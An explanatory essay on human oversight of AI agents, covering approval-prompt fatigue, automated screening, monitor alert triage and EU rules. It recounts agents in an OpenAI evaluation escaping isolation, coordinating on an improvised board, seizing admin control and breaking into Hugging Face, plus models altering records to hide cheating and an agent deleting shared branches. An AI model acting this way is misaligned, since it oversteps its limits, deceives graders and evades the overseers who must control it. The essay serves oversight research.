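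Some players did well by blocking nearly everything. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The game is informal evidence. Players were volunteers with no project to protect, and about 34 per cent of the commands were threats, far more than a programmer would meet at work. Players who expect a threat every few seconds look for one, which may be partly why they missed only a third, while Anthropic's testers, who had no warning, missed six in seven. The comparison between kinds of command is more trustworthy than the overall miss rate, because all the kinds appeared under the same conditions.

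### When asking more often lowers safety

Anthropic's decline from 17 to 5 per cent suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out the consequences with a model. A guard program scores each of an agent's actions for risk, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the person catches a dangerous action is

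*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*<sub>min</sub>, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring and *r*<sub>min</sub>, the lowest reliability, is 0.2. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, 60 per cent after 45, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through either because the guard allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold reduces the first risk but increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions. With *C* at 25, the safest policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was at the lowest reliability for nearly half the list.

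Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. Turan also labelled 83 of the 125 actions in the test set as needing approval or blocking, which makes danger look common.

Anthropic's data support the prediction of Turan's model that people catch fewer dangerous actions as they see more prompts. But a fresh reviewer in the model catches every dangerous action, while Anthropic's fresh testers caught about 17 per cent. If that figure is typical, cutting the number of prompts could at best restore detection to 17 per cent. Reliability in the model also depends only on how many prompts a person has seen. If people instead ignore prompts because nearly all are harmless, which prompts a designer removes would matter more. Removing only prompts for safe actions would help under either explanation.

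### Fewer prompts

The crudest way to reduce prompts is to let users switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of them. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

A sandbox is safer than approval prompts because it limits the damage an agent can do without relying on a person to read each request. It confines the agent to certain folders and restricts its network access, so commands can run inside it without a prompt. But someone has to configure the sandbox correctly, and tasks that need access beyond its limits can't run inside it.

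Standing rules did badly in Yan's experiment. One group set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, ask, or never allow. This cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the share of unrequested actions the group stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on each action individually. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the prompt appeared. They then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. Yan cannot say why, but the result is a reason not to judge a design by how many prompts it removes.

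### Automated screening

In auto mode, a false alarm usually causes one retry and takes none of the person's attention. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. The person is notified only if the agent needs a decision, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Screening should also raise the share of prompts worth reading, but people may not notice. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions and asked participants about the other ten, seven of which were unrequested. These participants stopped 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, no more than the group that was asked about every action. Ten prompts may be too few for people to learn how reliable a warning is, but an interface could tell them that a check had flagged the action.

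### Whole plans

With plan-level approval, a person approves the agent's plan once instead of approving each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans among the most informative things agents show people, and single-line raw commands among the least informative. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them.

But a plan that sounds harmless can still be dangerous when the agent carries it out. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. A reviewer would have approved the plan "delete old branches." Plan review can catch a bad idea early, but a separate check has to confirm that each command stays within what the person meant.

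### Consequences and reversibility

A prompt could instead state what the command will do and whether anyone can undo it. For the tidying command in the second folder, it might read: "Deletes the source code and its history. No backup exists." The prompts for the two folders would then differ, and the person would not need to understand the command itself.

Caper, a system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, first runs a command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace to find out what it will do. Caper records which files the command changed, which passwords it read and which network connections it attempted. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

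Caper's developers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless twin that used the same command. Without the report, the model let harm through in 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. With it, those figures fell to 7.8 and 1.0 per cent, as they would with a detector that was better at telling the two apart. When Caper replaced the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, with the same agent and model, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. The developers also built the tasks themselves. They ran auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, so the shipped product might do better.

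The approver in these tests was a program, and a tired person may ignore a report of a command's consequences as easily as the command itself. The threat that players missed most often in the browser game was a short command, which 65 per cent of them approved even though the log just above the prompt showed its real effect. So the prompt itself has to state the consequence in a few words.

Rollback also reduces how often an agent needs to ask for approval, because it can carry out actions that a person can easily reverse later. Rollback cannot recall an email or a password that has left the machine, so Caper blocks network access during the trial run. A prompt that names the effect still makes sense for actions that can't be undone this way. Researchers could test such prompts with Anthropic's method by planting one dangerous action and one harmless but alarming-looking one in each session,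 then showing half the testers the raw command and the other half its consequence.

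## How should alerts about AI behaviour reach the people who oversee it?

An approval prompt goes to the person who gave the agent its task. An organisation with hundreds of agents may want someone else to watch them too, but nobody can read everything they do. A monitor, a program that checks an AI system's actions or outputs, can pick out the suspicious ones. It sends alerts to an overseer, the person responsible for stopping or correcting the system.

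### From a flag to a stop

Suppose the hotel belongs to a chain whose AI agents answer guests, issue refunds and pay suppliers. One night an agent is about to pay a forged invoice. Six things have to go right for the chain to keep its money:

1. The monitor reads the proposed payment and gives it a risk score.
2. The score is above a threshold, so the monitor raises an alert.
3. The alert joins a queue and reaches the front while there is still time to act.
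4. An overseer sorts the queue, a step known as triage, and decides to investigate this alert.
5. If the overseer has no authority to stop the agent, they escalate the alert to someone who has.
6. That person halts the payment or gets it reversed.

A better monitor improves only the first two steps. A correct alert can still sit in the queue until the money is gone, or reach someone who mistakes the flagged activity for a supplier's routine change of bank account.

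### Ten harmful actions in 100,000

Suppose the chain's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor detects 99 per cent of the harmful actions and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of the others. A second, independent check examines every alert and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total | Share harmful |
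|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Alerts from the monitor | 9.9 | 999.9 | About 1,010 | 1% |
| Alerts after the second check | 8.9 | 10.0 | About 19 | 47% |

When dangerous behaviour is rare, most alerts from even an accurate monitor are false. At three minutes each, investigating 1,010 alerts takes about 50 hours, more than six people can manage in an eight-hour shift. One person can investigate 19 alerts in just under an hour.

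The second check also discards some true alerts. The monitor alone misses one harmful action every ten days, while the two together miss about one a day. The second check is still worth using if overseers could not have read all of the monitor's alerts. For example, if they had time for only 200 of the 1,010 alerts and picked them at random, they would find about two of the ten harmful actions.

### When the checks share a blind spot

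The figure of 19 alerts assumes that the second check is independent. If the second check is a similar model reading the same text, it may make the same mistakes as the monitor. The formula that nuclear engineers use for dependent human errors gives a rough estimate of the effect. With moderate dependence, the second check would let through about 15 per cent of the false alerts instead of 1 per cent, and the queue would hold about 160 alerts, of which only nine would be true.

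A second check that reviews only flagged actions cannot catch harmful actions that the monitor missed. If the monitor cannot detect forged invoices, the overseer gets a short, mostly accurate queue with no forged invoices in it.

To catch these, another monitor has to examine all the actions and use different evidence, such as the bank's records instead of the agent's messages. As with the caretaker and the night porter, the extra monitor adds little if both monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

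Reading a random sample of unflagged actions is a weak way to find harmful actions that the monitor missed. Even if the monitor missed five of the ten harmful actions every day, an overseer who read 100 unflagged actions a day would find a missed one only about every 200 days. Planting known harmful actions would reveal the monitor's failures much sooner, but only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant.

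### What security teams do with too many alerts

The closest existing job is in a security operations centre, where analysts read alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent corresponded to real attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49 per cent correctly matched the rule but had a legitimate business explanation, so they were nuisance alarms. A more accurate detector would not remove those unless it also had data on what the business was doing.

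Researchers who study these centres often measure alert fatigue by the state of the alert queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, uses measures such as the false-positive rate and the share of alerts left undecided. A computer can easily calculate these, but they can miss fatigue, because an analyst who dismissed every alert after a glance would leave none undecided.

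When a rule gives too many unwanted alerts, analysts usually add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance. One rule, for instance, alerted whenever certain security tasks on a Windows computer disappeared. Antivirus updates briefly removed those tasks, so the rule's maintainers excluded changes made by the computer's own account.

Each exclusion may be sensible, but they accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years. They lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for that kind of attack, which suggests that maintainers did not review the riskiest exclusions first.

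Some of these exclusions should last, since the harmless program that prompted them may still be in use. The study also measured changes to the rules, so it does not show how many attacks the exclusions hid. But the cause it identifies would apply to AI monitors too. People add an exclusion when unwanted alerts bother them, but to remove one, somebody has to find out why it is there. An organisation could give every exclusion an owner and an expiry date, so that somebody has to decide whether to keep it.

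### Alerts that OpenAI's staff investigated

The best account of how staff handled alerts about AI agents is of an incident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test. OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier signs.

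| Date | What people or tools detected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
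| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had brought down a shared software service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, shut the service down and revoked their credentials. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

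The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the alert about network scanning. The alert was correct and responders traced it to the right source, but the decision about what to do next was wrong. OpenAI now accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call decision. A plausible explanation is that people expect a hacking test to produce signs of hacking, so a true alert can look like a nuisance alarm. Alarm fatigue is another possibility, but OpenAI does not report how many other alerts the staff were handling. More specific wording might have helped with the first problem, because "agents are scanning systems outside their test" would be harder to mistake for expected test activity than "network scan detected".

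The failure in May happened at a different step, because one team's observation did not reach the people who later needed it. Staff who handled the July outage could repair the damaged service without realising that agents were cooperating. An alert about an agent should therefore link to earlier alerts and staff observations about the same model or evaluation.

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule works like the oxygen-mask rule for 737 pilots. Staff would now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it.

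A rule like this is practical only if false alerts are rare. Suppose staff can dismiss 80 per cent of false alerts within half an hour. They would still have to pause harmless work about 200 times a day with the monitor's original queue, compared with twice a day after the second check. OpenAI therefore has good reason to reserve the rule for its most severe alerts, provided the severity labels are right.

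OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for, and it does not say how many false alerts the monitoring gives. An earlier alert would also not have been enough by itself, since the June alert came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it.

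Companies also choose which incidents to publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had written to external websites until outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Readers can learn from published reports how a response failed, but they can't use them to estimate how often staff misread alerts.

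### Distinct formats for distinct hazards

Patterson's listeners confused cockpit sounds that shared a rhythm. Overseers may likewise confuse written alerts that all begin "Suspicious agent activity detected", because they have to read on to learn whether the agent is paying a forged invoice or sending out a list of guests. This applies a finding about sounds to text, but testing it would take little effort. The chain could show overseers past alerts in random order, ask what each one meant and what they would do, and put the answers in a confusion matrix.

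An alarm sound is the same every time, but a monitor that uses a language model may describe one hazard in different words on different days, or two hazards in similar words. A good compromise would be to put fixed fields at the top of each alert, such as the hazard, the system affected and whether anyone can undo the action, with the model's explanation underneath.

The list of hazards is also incomplete. An aircraft manufacturer can list most of the faults that need a warning, but agents may do things that nobody anticipated. OpenAI found that agents' behaviour did not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is now defining triggers for behaviour such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. A set of alert formats would still need one for "unclassified" behaviour, which would have included agents improvising a message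 board before anyone had thought of that. Unclassified alerts should not automatically go to the bottom of the queue.

### Who writes the summary?

Unlike a boiler's float, an AI agent often describes its own work, and an overseer with many alerts to read may rely on that description. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results.

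In OpenAI's tests, models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating from the automated grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Still, the attempts show why an alert should quote records that the agent cannot change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs.

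Such checks require someone to keep the logs. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 63 per cent required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did. The question combined keeping logs with using them, so the others may have had logs that they never looked at.

### How likely is the danger?

An alert that states how likely the danger is would help overseers decide what to read first. Laboratory results on such alarms are mixed, and the most relevant evidence on AI oversight is about what people want. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists, in four groups of three. Each person had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 students' answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

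Most participants began by regrading everything, but they could not finish and found it frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. Participants then designed better interfaces on paper. Several groups wanted confidence scores, and one person would have started with the grades that had the lowest confidence. All the groups wanted to sort or group the answers to focus on the important ones. Two deliberately left out a button to accept or reject each grade because they thought it would encourage people to regrade every answer.

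Faas and colleagues did not test whether the requested interfaces would help people find more errors. Grading is also slower and less dangerous than supervising agents that can spend money or delete files. Still, the workshops show that people given a supervisory job may go back to doing their previous job. An overseer of the hotel's agents might start checking every refund and have no time left for the forged invoice.

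A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate. The overseer needs to know what share of similar past alerts were real, which the chain can calculate from its own records (for example, "4 of the last 50 alerts like this were real"). If staff dismissed some real alerts by mistake, the calculated share will be too low. An unfamiliar kind of alert has no such record, so the message should say that the likelihood is unknown.

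Showing the likelihood can also bias the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people sometimes record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, because people who see it first tend to adopt it. The chain could use the likelihood to order the queue but hide the figure until the overseer writes a first assessment. That would add perhaps a minute per alert, which is reasonable for 19 alerts but not for 1,010.

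### What is the agent allowed to do?

The same action can need a different response depending on the agent's permissions. If an agent that can only draft payments prepares one to a fake supplier, the overseer can finish reading the alert before acting. If the agent can send payments itself, the money may already be gone. An overseer who confuses the two cases makes the same kind of error as a pilot who misreads the autopilot's mode.

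The monitor also has two modes, one that blocks and reports an action and one that only reports it. An alert should therefore state whether the action has happened, whether anything blocked it and what else the agent can do without permission. OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, including a second model that reviews risky actions. Someone used to the products could wrongly assume those safeguards were on. There is no sign that anyone made this mistake in June, so the evidence for displaying permissions still comes mainly from aircraft accidents.

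### When nobody answers

On 19 July, agents obtained 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, between the alert and the first attempt to stop the evaluation. A person who is asleep or reading other alerts may respond too slowly. OpenAI is working on a system that will end an evaluation automatically if the people on call do not respond within a short time.

Stopping an AI system when nobody answers an alert follows the same principle as the British train brake that acts when the driver does not answer the horn. This is well established for machines with a known safe state, and ending a test is usually safe. But stopping an agent while it is moving a company's records could leave half of them in the wrong place. A better default there might be to let it finish the current record and block the next, or to cut only its network access.

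The chain should choose the default for each type of agent in advance. It should also measure how long overseers take to answer alerts at night. If they usually need 20 minutes and an agent can empty an account in two, the agent has to wait for an answer before paying.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

So far the overseer has had a fixed level of skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that this is too optimistic because current agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires. Their argument, published in August 2026, has four main steps:

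1. An overseer needs to pay attention, know what the agent is doing and understand the work well enough to recognise a mistake.
2. Agents produce more material than a person can read and ask for many routine approvals, so overseers stop looking closely.
3. As agents do more of the work, people get less practice at it and become less able to judge it or take over.
4. If developers train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful.

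The third step applies the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

The evidence for the second step is the strongest. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer of the planted dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Code review records show a longer-term decline that could have a similar cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of changed code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI and 46 per cent for other changes. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes made without AI. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, but the changes may also have become longer or cleaner.

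Evidence for the third step is less direct. Some of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. An effect on essay writers does not show that an experienced engineer will lose the ability to judge an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a possible feedback loop. Researchers would have to show that agents trained on tired people's approvals produce less informative summaries to confirm it.

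Fatigue and loss of skill also need different remedies. A break may restore a tired overseer's attention, while someone who has forgotten how to check an invoice needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose both breaks and practice, along with rotating staff between tasks and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval. They also propose planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. In the hotel chain, two planted alerts a day would give 60 results in a month, enough to reveal a high miss rate.

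Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people disagree with agents less often as they tire. They cite a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, which examined how workload, complex work and repeated alerts relate to alert fatigue in clinical software. But people may also disagree less because the agent has improved. Planting errors to see whether people catch them avoids that problem, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that either method can turn into surveillance of staff.

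One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the task is running. That difference is real, but people could still adapt. Anthropic has reported that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be learning when to pay attention, although the number of interruptions does not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

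Others expect better tools to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary, but doubt that an interface can make up for long shifts or an overseer who does not understand the work. They also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust. I think how the work is divided between the program and the overseer matters more than the amount of explanation, so the program should remove as many harmless alerts as it safely can to give the overseer time to investigate the rest.

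*The End of Code Review* (2026), published two months before Mitchell and colleagues' paper, takes the more radical view that people should stop reviewing agents' code, because human review gives no real assurance and cannot keep up, and agents now review code at least as well. It sees much the same weakness in human review as Mitchell and colleagues do but draws the opposite conclusion. It may be right about routine faults, just as auto mode caught far more planted commands than people did. But agents built on similar models may share blind spots, and someone still has to decide what the agents are permitted to do. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the hope that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, because it depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

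### What rules and agreed principles require

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes, agreed on research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. In their accompanying guidance on agents, they accept that people cannot approve every action. They recommend reserving human decisions for defined points, set by how risky and reversible the action is, and relaxing the requirements only as an agent proves reliable.

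The guidance also recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent instead of relying on the agent's own reports, and that the agent be unable to interfere with the means of stopping it. It favours graded responses, from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating or shutting it down. These are sensible starting points because so many developers and researchers agree on them, but the guidance notes that the evidence behind its principles varies considerably.

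In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will make some of this a legal duty. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so an ordinary coding agent may fall outside it. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
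- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 does not limit how many alerts an overseer may receive or set a minimum share of harmful actions they must catch. A provider could offer a stop button and fully explain every alert, yet send one person 1,010 alerts a day. To find out whether that person can oversee the system effectively, the provider would have to plant harmful actions among the ordinary ones during a normal shift and count how many the overseer stops in time.
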